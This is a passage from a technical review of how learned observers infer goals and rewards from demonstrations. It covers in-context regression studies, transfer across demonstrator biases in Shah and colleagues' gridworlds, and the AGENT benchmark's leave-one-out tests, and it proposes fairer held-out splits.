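The theorem describes an observer that minimises its loss perfectly on an unlimited supply of tasks. A real network is trained imperfectly on a finite list of tasks, so it may learn something narrower or broader than the generator's posterior. The clearest evidence comes from studies of transformers that learn "in context" on simpler problems with known ideal answers. The transformer receives a few examples of a new task as input and makes a prediction without changing its weights, much as an observer does with demonstrations.

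Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained a network on linear regression tasks. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights w, and each example is an input x with the answer w·x plus noise. They drew a fixed number of training tasks from a Gaussian distribution, then tested the network on new tasks from the same distribution. Two formulas give the ideal predictions. If only the training tasks are possible, the best estimate of w is an average of their weights that gives more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. If every task in the Gaussian distribution is possible, the best estimate comes from ridge regression, which fits the examples while pulling the weights towards zero.

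A one-dimensional case shows how much the formulas can differ. Suppose the training tasks are w = −1 and w = 1, the noise variance is 0.25 as in the experiments, and a new task has w = 0.4. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.4, the training-task formula gives an estimate of 0.92 for w, and ridge regression gives 0.32. After ten such examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.39. More examples make the training-task estimate worse because that formula gives weight only to the two training tasks.

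With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the training-task formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More data on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the training-task formula below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the transformer did well on new tasks because it had not fully minimised its training loss.

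This result is consistent with the theorem, which lets the number of tasks grow without limit. With an unlimited supply of Gaussian tasks, ridge regression is the posterior mean. The result suggests that an observer trained on 1,280 tasks could be partly matching demonstrations to remembered tasks, although the regression threshold is little guide to where one would lie for a robot arm. The network went from learning a list of goals to learning the whole generator family, but the experiment didn't test it on a held-out family, because the new regression tasks came from the same Gaussian distribution as the training tasks.

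Later work suggests that this breadth can disappear as training continues. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) estimates a network's prior by having it generate examples and checking which tasks they imply. With more training tasks, the prior moved from the training list towards the full population. With 32 tasks, however, the network first behaved as if any task in the population were possible and later specialised in the training list. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that behaviour depends similarly on the number of tasks and the length of training. Transformers trained for a million steps on sequences from 8 to 1,024 random processes matched one of four formulas, two that memorise and two that generalise. A developer who stopped training when the score on the training tasks was best could therefore choose the narrower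 network.

### Outside the training population

Some networks generalise to tasks outside their training distribution. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) builds its tasks from low-dimensional subspaces and proves that enough variety among them lets a model handle tasks with zero probability density in training. Experiments with GPT-2, an early language-model architecture, support this result. An observer may therefore still succeed outside the training distribution, even though the supervised reward inference theorem gives no guarantee there. But success depends on what the new tasks share with the training tasks, and *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes in its review that earlier work found departures from Bayesian prediction outside the training families.

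In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) give a transformer information about the new population at inference time. The transformer receives examples from related tasks with the same prior, 20 of them in the main experiments, before the examples of the target task. The equivalent for reward inference would be to show the observer how a new kind of demonstrator behaves on several tasks with known rewards before it has to infer an unknown one.

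In simulations, this worked for moderate changes. A network trained on priors in which extreme values are rare still predicted well when extreme values were somewhat more common. Its predictions got much worse when they were so common that the prior had no finite variance, unless the training mixture included similar priors. An explicit Bayesian method given the same information improved and failed in nearly the same cases, so the failures came largely from the range of priors in training rather than from a defect in the network.

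On real temperature records, the extra examples could make results worse. When the training data covered the whole year, adding two related datasets improved the test loss from −2.02 to −2.33 (lower is better). Zhu and colleagues then trained on the first half of 2019, except for its last two weeks, which they used to choose the model, and tested on the second half. The related datasets improved the loss on those two weeks from −1.28 to −2.06, but worsened it on the second half of the year from −0.39 to 7.13. The ranking of settings by validation loss was almost the reverse of their ranking by test loss, so choosing a model by validation loss would have favoured settings that did worse on the test, as with the nearer-object shortcut.

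### Good decisions without Bayesian inference

Even on familiar tasks, a network can score like a Bayesian observer without being one. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested transformers that choose among several options with unknown average payoffs for two properties of Bayesian inference. First, predictions should depend only on the relevant totals, such as how often each option was tried and what it paid, and not on the order of the results. Second, if the network simulates many possible futures using its own predictions, its average belief across those futures should equal its present belief.

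The networks failed every test of the first property and all but two tests of the second. Some of them nevertheless made decisions almost as good as those of Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method, so decision quality is weak evidence about the method behind it. The tiny p-values don't show that the deviations were large, because with 5,000 samples per test, even small deviations can be statistically significant. When Chen and colleagues redesigned two of the networks to ignore order, those networks passed the order test by construction but still failed the other tests.

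### Inferring rewards from a person's choices

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) applies in-context learning directly to rewards. The observer sees several of a person's choices between pairs of options and must predict the next one. An option's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the person chooses with Boltzmann-rational probabilities. The weights θ, which differ from person to person, are what has to transfer.

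A simple one-layer transformer provably gives wrong probabilities for some people, even with unlimited data. It averages the observed choices and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, but the average doesn't increase in proportion to the person's true weights, θ. If the two options always differ by one unit in a single feature, the average is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4. A multiplier that is correct for θ = 1 therefore gives an estimate of 2.1 for a person whose true weight is 4. The transformer then predicts that this person will choose the better option 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%.

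Sun and colleagues' proof covers only the one-layer model, so it doesn't support their conclusion that choices alone are insufficient for any transformer. Under their own assumptions, the frequency of each choice indicates how strong the preference is, and ordinary logistic regression would recover θ from enough varied choices. The choices therefore contain enough information, and the obstacle is the fixed multiplier.

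Their remedy is to add response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In their model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in reward, so a fixed multiplier is enough. They trained on simulated people from two populations and tested on people from those populations and from a third:

| Information given to the observer | Test population | One-layer model | GPT-2 |
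|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Familiar | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Choices only | New | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Choices and response times | Familiar | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| Choices and response times | New | 89.1% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved accuracy on the new population but somewhat reduced it on the familiar ones. The drops of 15 and 23 percentage points without response times aren't transfer gaps in the sense used here, because no observer was trained on the new population for comparison. The test also changes only the goals, since all the simulated people make decisions by the same process. To reduce noise in the response times, the method averages over several simulated people with identical preferences.

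The final experiment used choices between pairs of foods by 42 human participants. Sun and colleagues treated a small group as a new type of person and trained GPT-2 on the rest. After 16 choices, accuracy without response times was 67.5% for familiar participants and 63.1% for new ones. With response times, it was 71.0% and 70.5%. The decisions were no longer simulated, but GPT-2 had trained on human choices from the same experiment, so the test covered new individuals making a familiar kind of choice.

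## Changing the demonstrator's bias between training and test

In the tests of Supervised Reward Inference, each observer was trained and tested on the same kind of demonstrator. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained planners on optimal and on Boltzmann-rational agents, then used them to infer the rewards of biased agents. They wanted to test whether a model should learn a demonstrator's biases from data or assume that it has none, but their results also show how well reward inference transfers from one bias to another.

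### Twelve kinds of demonstrator

Each world is a random 14 by 14 grid with walls and seven squares that carry a positive or negative reward. The demonstrator can move in four directions or stay where it is, and a move sometimes slips sideways. There are six ways of planning:

- The optimal demonstrator plans without mistakes.
- The myopic one looks only a few steps ahead, so it goes to a nearby reward and never considers a larger one further away.
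- The naive hyperbolic discounter gives too much weight to immediate rewards and doesn't foresee that it will do so again later.
- The sophisticated hyperbolic discounter has the same preferences but plans around its future temptations.
- The overconfident one overestimates how reliably its moves succeed, so it takes short paths beside heavy penalties.
- The underconfident one underestimates this and takes long detours.

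Each also has a noisy version, which applies the Boltzmann rule to the values its planner computes. The noisy version of the optimal demonstrator is the ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent.

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the effect with an agent deciding whether to join a gym, using k = 1. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the step after that gives 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home. A naive agent buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated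 agent foresees this and doesn't join. In the gridworlds, the naive discounter stops at a small reward on its way to a large one, and the sophisticated discounter takes a longer and riskier route to avoid the small one.

### Recovering a reward through a learned planner

The planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate value iteration. A convolution, which applies the same small filter at every square, computes the value of each action from the rewards and the values of neighbouring squares. The network then takes the largest of these values as the square's new value and repeats the two steps ten times. Training adjusts the filters, so the network can learn a distorted version of planning, such as one in which moves never slip.

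Shah and colleagues trained the planner on 7,000 worlds with known rewards, adjusting its weights until its action probabilities matched the demonstrator's policy. They then inferred an unknown reward by fixing the weights and adjusting the reward instead. The algorithm starts with a guess at each square's reward, runs the planner and compares its output with the observed policy. It then works backwards through the network to find which small change in each square's reward would reduce the mismatch, makes those changes and repeats.

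The reward inferred from a demonstrator's choices depends on the assumed planner. For example, if a Boltzmann planner's β is halved, the differences in reward must be twice as large to explain the same choices.

### The results as a transfer table

The score is the true reward earned by a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible true reward. In the table below, the first two score columns are for planners trained on a fixed kind of agent, and the third is for planners trained on the demonstrator's own kind. The last column uses an almost exact planner, which assumes the demonstrator is optimal, in place of the neural network.

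| Demonstrator | Trained on optimal agents | Trained on Boltzmann-rational agents | Trained on its own kind | Exact planner, assumes optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 96.7% |
| Myopic | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 98.9% |
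| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Noisy naive | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 83.4% |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 8.7% |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| Average | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

The transfer gap, measured against the own-kind score, is 83 points when the planner is trained on optimal agents and tested on Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, but only 13 points in the reverse case.

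On the five demonstrators with systematic bias but no noise, planners trained on optimal agents averaged 86.4%, almost the same as the 86.5% for planners trained on the correct bias. On overconfident demonstrators, the planner trained on optimal agents did better by five points.

Bias mattered more when both training and test included noise. The planner trained on Boltzmann-rational agents fell 21 points short of the own-kind score on noisy naive discounters and 24 points short on noisy sophisticated ones. On the other three noisy biased demonstrators, the gap was at most five points.

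More accurate planning doesn't make up for a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's bias. The exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward from optimal demonstrators, 11 percentage points more than the neural network, but only 8.7% from Boltzmann-rational ones. Its scores on noisy demonstrators closely match those of the network trained on optimal agents, so the network's approximation errors probably didn't cause the failures.

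The table covers only 34 of the 144 combinations of training and test that are possible with twelve kinds of demonstrator. Shah and colleagues never trained a planner on myopic agents and tested it on overconfident ones, for example, or trained one on several biases at once.

### Why noise did more damage than bias

Shah and colleagues conjecture that scores are high on noiseless demonstrators because a model that assumes optimality can still locate the best square if a biased agent eventually reaches it. A policy that goes to that square and stays there earns most of the reward. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that the score mostly depended on finding the most rewarding square. A bias that changes only the route to that square would then have little effect on the score.

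Reward inference probably fails on noisy demonstrators because a wrong reward can fit their moves better than the true one, though the experiments didn't test this. Suppose a planner assigns a 99% probability to the better of two moves, but the demonstrator takes it only 70% of the time. Under the true reward, the planner's average loss is −0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01, or 1.39. Under a reward that makes the moves equally good, the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. Shrinking all the rewards wouldn't help, because an optimal agent acts the same way if every reward is halved. Such a planner predicts 70% only when the moves are nearly tied, and creating near-ties all over the grid removes the differences that identify the best square.

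A planner trained on Boltzmann-rational agents has an easier task when the demonstrator is consistent, because it can fit consistent behavior by exaggerating the differences between rewards without necessarily changing their order.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for exact planners, assuming the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still leads to a reward that ranks policies correctly. By contrast, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a model that assumes optimality tolerates no misspecification. The high scores on noiseless biased demonstrators don't contradict this, because the theorem requires the right set of optimal policies, while the benchmark gives partial credit.

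Noise alone can't explain the whole pattern. The planner trained on optimal agents recovered 86.7% from noisy underconfident demonstrators but 77.7% from noisy myopic ones, and the reason is unclear. The same Boltzmann rule can produce different error rates in different demonstrators, which complicates the comparison. With β = 1, an agent that values one move one unit more than another picks the worse move 27% of the time. If a bias increases that difference to three units, the agent picks the worse move 5% of the time.

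### Adapting without known rewards

Shah and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require knowing any of the demonstrator's rewards. It starts with a planner trained on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies. This raised the average score from 67.0% to 86.4%, and the score on Boltzmann-rational demonstrators from 8.5% to 91.3%. Much of the transfer gap therefore closed without labelled examples, although the method used a lot of data on the new demonstrator's behaviour.

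The optimal starting point was essential. Without it, the method recovered an average of 2.6% of the reward, because an agent that maximises a reward behaves the same as one that minimises its negative. Yet the version without it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do after the walls moved. It predicted 72.4% of optimal demonstrators' actions, compared with 62.0% for the planner trained on optimal demonstrators. The exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward but predicted 25.7% of actions, partly because several moves are often equally good. Predictive accuracy, the main measure for ToMnet, is therefore a poor substitute for testing the inferred reward.

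### Near-ceiling scores on the same benchmark

Schwarzer and colleagues reran the benchmark with a version of Supervised Reward Inference that maps a demonstrator's policy directly to a reward for every square. Over 30 trials, it came close to the maximum score for all twelve kinds of demonstrator and matched or beat the planners trained on that same kind of demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it did better because it didn't have to learn a planner and then invert it.

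These scores replace only the own-kind column of the table, because the rerun kept the same kind of demonstrator in training and test. The transfer gap could be larger than before, because a higher own-kind score leaves room for a larger drop and a direct mapping has no built-in model of planning to help it interpret unfamiliar behaviour.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A demonstrator's bias also affects how much its behaviour can reveal to an observer that understands the bias perfectly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this by changing one part at a time of the Bellman update, the formula that value iteration repeats. Their scheme also gives a way to sort biases into families:

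| Part of planning that changes | Resulting biases |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| Beliefs about what actions lead to | Illusion of control, optimism, pessimism |
| Perception of rewards | Loss aversion and reduced sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding rewards over time | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Weight of later rewards | Two kinds of myopia, hyperbolic discounting |

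In small random environments, Chan and colleagues gave an exact Bayesian observer the correct model of each demonstrator and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward. With enough data, every type of irrationality except distorted perception of rewards had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. With 30 observed steps, strong optimism was the most informative.

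A rational agent often acts the same way under many different rewards. Suppose action A has a reward of 1, 2, 3 or 4 and action B has a reward of 0. A rational agent always picks A, so its choices don't reveal which of the four rewards A has. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks A 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, respectively, so enough observations identify the reward.

A simulated driving task with four possible rewards showed the same effect. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged similarly under all four, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 from assigning them equal probability. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed made it leave the road to overtake, and the loss fell to 0.690.

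These gains depend on using the correct model of the demonstrator. When the observer wrongly treated systematically biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than the prior alone. Inferences that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength were often still much better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

Chan and colleagues attribute the small benefit of learning biases in the earlier gridworlds to the weakness of the neural planner. This explains at most part of it, because an exact planner with the wrong assumption recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% of the reward from noiseless biased demonstrators, leaving little for a correct bias model to gain. The measures also differ. Log loss heavily penalises confidence in a wrong reward, while the gridworld score is unaffected by any error that doesn't change which square is best.

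### Recent studies with parts of the test

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) studies robot policies instead of reward inference. It trains policies for highway driving and object handover against several models of human behaviour, then tests each policy against every model. Policies trained against the most human-like models didn't consistently score highest when tested on those models. Similarly, training on the overconfident demonstrators wasn't the best preparation for being tested on them.

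*GRAIL* (2026) tests whether an observer can recognise the goal of an agent that habitually prefers one of several equally short paths. After learning from ten of these paths per goal, the observer identified the goal perfectly from 20–40% of a new path, while a method that assumed no preference between the paths did worse. However, the observer was tested on the same habits it had trained on. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares accuracy on familiar and new agents, but the new agents may have the same kinds of bias as the familiar ones.

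In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) use an agent's actions to infer which objects it tends to notice or overlook, including in driving scenarios taken from real traffic. This kind of inattention is absent from the gridworld benchmark, so it is a good candidate for a held-out family.

### A fair leave-one-bias-out split

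A fair test would train an observer on several families of bias, test it on another, and repeat this until each family has been left out once. The five biases in the gridworlds form only two families. Overconfidence and underconfidence both distort the demonstrator's beliefs about what its actions lead to, and one parameter can produce either. If a move succeeds 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them gives a believed success rate of 97%, while taking square roots instead gives 59%.

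The naive, sophisticated and myopic demonstrators all change the weight of later rewards. The naive and sophisticated demonstrators are both hyperbolic discounters and differ only in what they expect of their future selves, while myopia is a discount function that drops to zero after a few steps. Chan and colleagues found that an observer that mistook one kind of myopia for another still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Holding out one of these biases while training on another would therefore be more like changing a parameter than holding out a family.

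Biases in the same family are not necessarily interchangeable. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data from a hyperbolic discounter can leave its reward too uncertain to determine the best policy for an exponential discounter. Some of the loss on a held-out discounter may therefore be unavoidable, which is another reason to report the transfer gap beside the raw score. Designers could also check how distinct two families are before training by running both planners in the same worlds and counting the squares where they choose different actions.

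To have enough families, the split could add loss aversion, caring only about the best moment, and inattention. Optimism is less suitable as a separate family because it also distorts beliefs about the outcomes of actions.

Noise level needs a train-test split separate from the one for bias. For the planner trained on optimal agents, the transfer gap is 83 points when only noise is added to the demonstrators, −5 when only overconfidence is added, and 72 when both are added, so nearly all of the combined gap comes from noise rather than the new bias. A sound design would test the observer on a new bias at a familiar noise level, a familiar bias at a new noise level, and both changes together. It should match noise levels by how often demonstrators choose an action that their own planner rates as worse, since equal values of β can give very different error rates.

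More demonstrations can average out random mistakes, but they make a consistent mistake look more and more like a preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on the human ratings used to train language models, notes that neural networks can often tolerate many random errors in their training labels but tend to absorb systematic ones.

The own-kind score comes from an observer trained on the held-out family. That observer should be trained on the same number of tasks, and the same worlds and rewards, as the observer under test. Developers should separately report results after the observer under test adapts to unlabelled behaviour from the held-out family, since adapting to 8,000 such policies raised the result from 8.5% to 91.3%.

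The worlds would also have to change, because in the original gridworlds a rule that puts all the reward on the square where the demonstrator settles would probably score well on most noiseless demonstrators, whatever their bias. A better set would include many worlds where a biased agent settles in the wrong place, or where the best policy depends on weighing several rewards against the risks of reaching them.

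## AGENT: leaving out trial types and whole scenarios

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues included leave-one-out tests in *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark of short 3D animations, but they left out kinds of situation instead of kinds of bias. The agents always plan efficiently, while the obstacles, the available objects and the clues to the agents' preferences vary between situations. When Shu and colleagues left one kind of trial out of training, a neural network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, while the performance of an observer with a built-in planner hardly changed.

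### Trials modelled on infant experiments

Infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, and developmental psychologists use this to find out what infants expect of other agents. AGENT's trials have the same structure as those experiments. One or more familiarisation videos show how an agent behaves. A test video then shows the agent doing something that either fits this behaviour (the expected version) or doesn't (the surprising version). The observer gives each test video a surprise rating, which is used in place of looking time.

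There are four scenarios:

- Goal preferences: the agent chooses one of two objects during familiarisation. It's surprising if the agent goes to the other object in the test.
- Action efficiency: the agent gets past an obstacle to reach an object. In most trials the obstacle then disappears or matters less, and it's surprising if the agent still takes the old route.
- Unobserved constraints: the agent makes a detour, part of which happens behind a screen. It's surprising if the screen drops and there is nothing behind it that explains the detour.
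- Cost-reward trade-offs: the familiarisation videos show how much effort the agent will spend on each object. It's surprising if the agent then chooses the object it was less willing to work for.

These divide into 13 trial types, numbered by scenario: 1.1 to 1.4, 2.1 to 2.5, 3.1 and 3.2, and 4.1 and 4.2.

A program generated 9,240 videos with seven object shapes and six types of obstacle, including walls, ramps and bridges. The videos make up 3,360 trials: 1,920 for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. The training and validation trials contain only expected test videos, so an observer never sees surprising behaviour before the testing trials. It has to learn agents' normal behaviour well enough to notice a departure from it.

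Suppose N₊ surprising and N₋ expected test videos share the same familiarisation videos, and the observer gives them ratings r⁺ and r⁻. The score is

accuracy = (1 / N₊N₋) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(r⁺ᵢ > r⁻ⱼ)

where 1(·) is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Accuracy is therefore the share of pairs in which the surprising video gets the higher rating, and guessing scores 0.5. Only the order counts, so ratings of 51 and 50 earn as much as ratings of 100 and 0.

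Shu and colleagues also collected ratings from 300 people. A single person ordered 91% of the pairs correctly, and the averaged ratings ordered all of them correctly.

### A network and a built-in planner

The first observer, ToMnet-G, adapts the original ToMnet to these scenes. A graph neural network encodes each moment of a video as a set of entities (the agent, the objects and the obstacles) and the relations between them. A second network processes these encodings in sequence. Like the original, ToMnet-G summarises the agent's character and mental state, but it then predicts a small change in the agent's position instead of the probability of each action. It adds this change to the current position and repeats the process to predict a whole path. The surprise rating increases with the distance between the real path and the predicted one.

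The second observer is BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge. It has four steps:

1. It rebuilds the scene inside a physics engine, using the positions and sizes of the entities.
2. It proposes values for the physics parameters, such as the strength of friction, and the agent parameters, which are the reward of each object and the cost of effort.
3. A planner finds the path with the best balance of reward and cost under those values. If this path is close to the one in the familiarisation video, the proposed values become more probable.
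4. BIPaCK takes the probable values to the test scene and simulates what the agent should do there. The surprise rating depends on how far the real path departs from the simulated ones.

The third step applies inverse planning to the physics as well as the rewards. Suppose an agent climbs a wall to reach a cone, at a cost of 2, when it could have reached a ball at a cost of 1. If it plans efficiently, R(cone) − 2 is greater than R(ball) − 1, so the cone's reward exceeds the ball's by more than 1. BIPaCK would predict that the agent will choose the cone again if both cost the same to reach.

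### What happened when trial types were missing

Shu and colleagues defined four tests of generalisation. The first leaves one trial type out of training and tests on it, and the second does the same with a whole scenario. The other two are harsher: the observer trains on a single trial type and faces the other types in the same scenario, or trains on a single scenario and faces the other three. The main results cover the first two tests, with each type or scenario left out in turn:

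| Training data | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All trial types | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| All but the tested type | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| All but the tested scenario | 0.71 | 0.94 |

ToMnet-G almost matched a single human when it was trained on all trial types and scenarios. Its transfer gap was 25 points when a trial type was left out of training and 19 when a scenario was left out, compared with 2 points for BIPaCK in each case. Since guessing scores 0.5, leaving out a type removed about five-eighths of ToMnet-G's advantage over chance. The smaller amount of training data probably didn't cause this drop, because training still included 12 of the 13 types.

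Leaving out a scenario hurt performance less than leaving out a trial type. This is odd, because leaving out a scenario removes every similar trial and so should be the harder test. The trial types may explain the result.

### Control trials

Shu and colleagues designed many of the trial types as controls, in which a simple cue that works elsewhere is useless or misleading. An observer that relies on the cue will do well on some types and badly on others, while one that understands the agent should do well on all. The table lists four such cues.

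| Simple rule | Types where it works | Types that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the object that is easier to reach | 1.2, 1.4, 4.2 | 1.1, 1.3, 4.1: both objects are equally easy to reach |
| The agent makes a detour if the scene contains an obstacle | 2.1 | 2.2: the obstacle is out of the way |
| The agent takes the path closest to a straight line | 2.1 to 2.4 | 2.5: that path goes through an obstacle |
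| A hidden detour is surprising only if there is no obstacle behind the screen | 3.1 | 3.2: there is an obstacle, but it doesn't justify the detour |

Shu and colleagues identified the first rule, another form of the nearer-object shortcut, as a shortcut in types 1.2 and 1.4. The preferred object is easier to reach in both tests, so an observer can expect the right choice without using the familiarisation video. Even after training on every type, ToMnet-G did much better on these two than on types 1.1 and 1.3, where only the agent's earlier choice reveals its preference. If the four types counted equally, an observer that knew nothing about preferences could score 0.75 on the scenario by following the rule in types 1.2 and 1.4 and guessing in the other two.

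The controls would be stronger if one of them reversed this cue. In every goal-preference trial, the preferred object is at least as easy to reach in the test as the other one, so the shortcut never scores below chance. A reversed trial must be designed carefully, because an agent may reasonably give up its favourite if it becomes too hard to reach. In the example above, the cone is worth at least one unit more than the ball, so we can't tell whether the agent should still choose it when reaching it takes two more units of effort. But if the agent had spent three extra units of effort to reach the cone during familiarisation, it should still spend one extra unit in the test. The easier-object rule would get every such trial wrong.

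Type 2.5 does contain a reversal. When Shu and colleagues left this type out of training, ToMnet-G scored 0.05 on it, putting 95% of the pairs in the wrong order. Random guessing would have scored about 0.5, so ToMnet-G must have been applying a rule that is consistently wrong on this type.

The other four action-efficiency types make it fairly clear that the rule was to expect the straightest path. In each of them the obstacle has gone, moved, shrunk or changed into something easier to pass, so the agent should take a straighter path than before. In type 2.5 the obstacle is wider, so the agent should take a longer path, and repeating the old one would mean passing through something solid. An observer that expects the straightest path would find that impossible movement less surprising than the longer path. ToMnet-G had seen agents avoid obstacles in many other trials, but it apparently hadn't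 learned that agents can't pass through them.

This may also explain why leaving out the whole scenario did less harm. An observer that has never seen types 2.1 to 2.4 has had less opportunity to learn the rule that fails on type 2.5. If all 13 types counted equally, raising the type 2.5 score from 0.05 to chance would lift the average from 0.65 to about 0.68, more than half of the difference between the two tests. Training on similar situations can therefore be worse than training on none if they all share a regularity that the new situation breaks.

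Reporting the types separately is essential for finding such problems. ToMnet-G's overall score of 0.90 gave no hint of either weakness.

### How much BIPaCK was given

Most of the knowledge BIPaCK needs doesn't come from training, so its small transfer gap is weak evidence of general skill. Its physics engine prevents solid objects from passing through each other, so its planner would never choose the surprising path in type 2.5, whether or not that type was in the training data. BIPaCK uses training only to set its parameters, so leaving out a trial type takes away very little. The 2-point gap mainly shows that those settings carry over from one situation to another.

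Exact information about the objects is another advantage. In the main results, both observers worked from the true states of the entities, while the human raters had to watch the videos. This doesn't explain the difference between the two observers, but it does mean that the score of 0.96 isn't directly comparable to the 0.91 for a single person.

The planner is the more important built-in advantage. BIPaCK assumes that agents weigh reward against effort and choose efficient paths. The program that made the animations gave every agent exactly this behaviour, so no test in AGENT leaves out the behaviour model that BIPaCK depends on. In the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour failed badly on Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. BIPaCK might cope better, since it doesn't require the observed path to match its plan exactly, but AGENT has no careless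 or biased agents to test this on.

It is still fair to build in this knowledge, because solidity and efficient action apply in a huge range of situations, and infants seem to expect both in their first year. Shu and colleagues conclude that an observer must either learn or start with a representation of how agents plan, including costs, rewards and the physics of objects. Their results show that such a representation is enough to do well on AGENT. They are weaker evidence that it's necessary, because ToMnet-G is only one network, trained on fewer than 2,000 trials. BIPaCK and ToMnet-G also differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether BIPaCK's performance depends more on its planner or its physics.

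Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, separated these two ingredients on a different set of animations. In their dataset, PHASE, two agents move around a flat scene with walls and movable objects. The observer identifies each agent's goal from 36 possibilities and judges whether the agents are friendly, neutral or adversarial. Their own observer, SIMPLE, resembles BIPaCK. It proposes goals, relationships and physical strengths, simulates the result, and favours the proposals that best reproduce the observed movements.

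Ying and colleagues then replaced the physical simulation with symbolic descriptions of the scene and kept the inverse planning. When the two agents had unrelated goals, this reduced version was good at recognising that their relationship was neutral, but it identified only 35% of the goals. The full version identified goals about as well as people did in three of the four kinds of scene. Planning without physics was therefore not enough on PHASE, and the same may be true of AGENT, because costs there depend on walls, ramps and gaps.

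When the agents competed for the same object, SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals, compared with 76% for people, and often mistook competition for one agent trying to hinder the other. A graph network trained on the same dataset got none of the relationships right in these scenes. It tended to classify them as cooperation, probably because two agents pulling at an object move together much like two agents carrying it. This looks like another shortcut, but it isn't a failure to transfer, because the training and test videos came from the same generator.

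For PHASE, Ying and colleagues also had three people control the agents and asked viewers how likely humans would be to behave as the agents did. The average rating was 4.06 out of 5 for the human-controlled agents and 3.98 for the generated ones. Viewers identified the goals about equally well for both kinds of agent.

### Whether the splits are too small

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, developed a similar benchmark at the same time as AGENT. They call the differences between AGENT's training and test sets "relatively minor" and note that AGENT has no irrational agents, unreachable goals or scenes with several agents. They still consider the two benchmarks complementary.

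Their criticism is fair for the single-type test, where a new trial often differs from a familiar one only in the size or position of an obstacle. It's less fair for the scenario test, because an observer that has only seen agents choose between objects faces a substantially different problem when it has to decide whether a hidden obstacle would explain a detour. Still, both tests use the same agent generator as training, and four scenarios are few to generalise from.

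If the splits introduce only minor differences, ToMnet-G's failure is more serious, because a small change was enough to reverse its expectations. BIPaCK's success is also less impressive, because it never had to handle an agent or a world that its designers hadn't prepared it for.

Some recent tests make even smaller changes. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, the new agents have independently sampled preferences, but they come from the same simulator and appear in the same eight belief configurations as the training agents. That test can detect an observer that has memorised its 15 training agents, but it has no equivalent of type 2.5, where a rule that worked on all the related trials gives the wrong answer.

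### Later results

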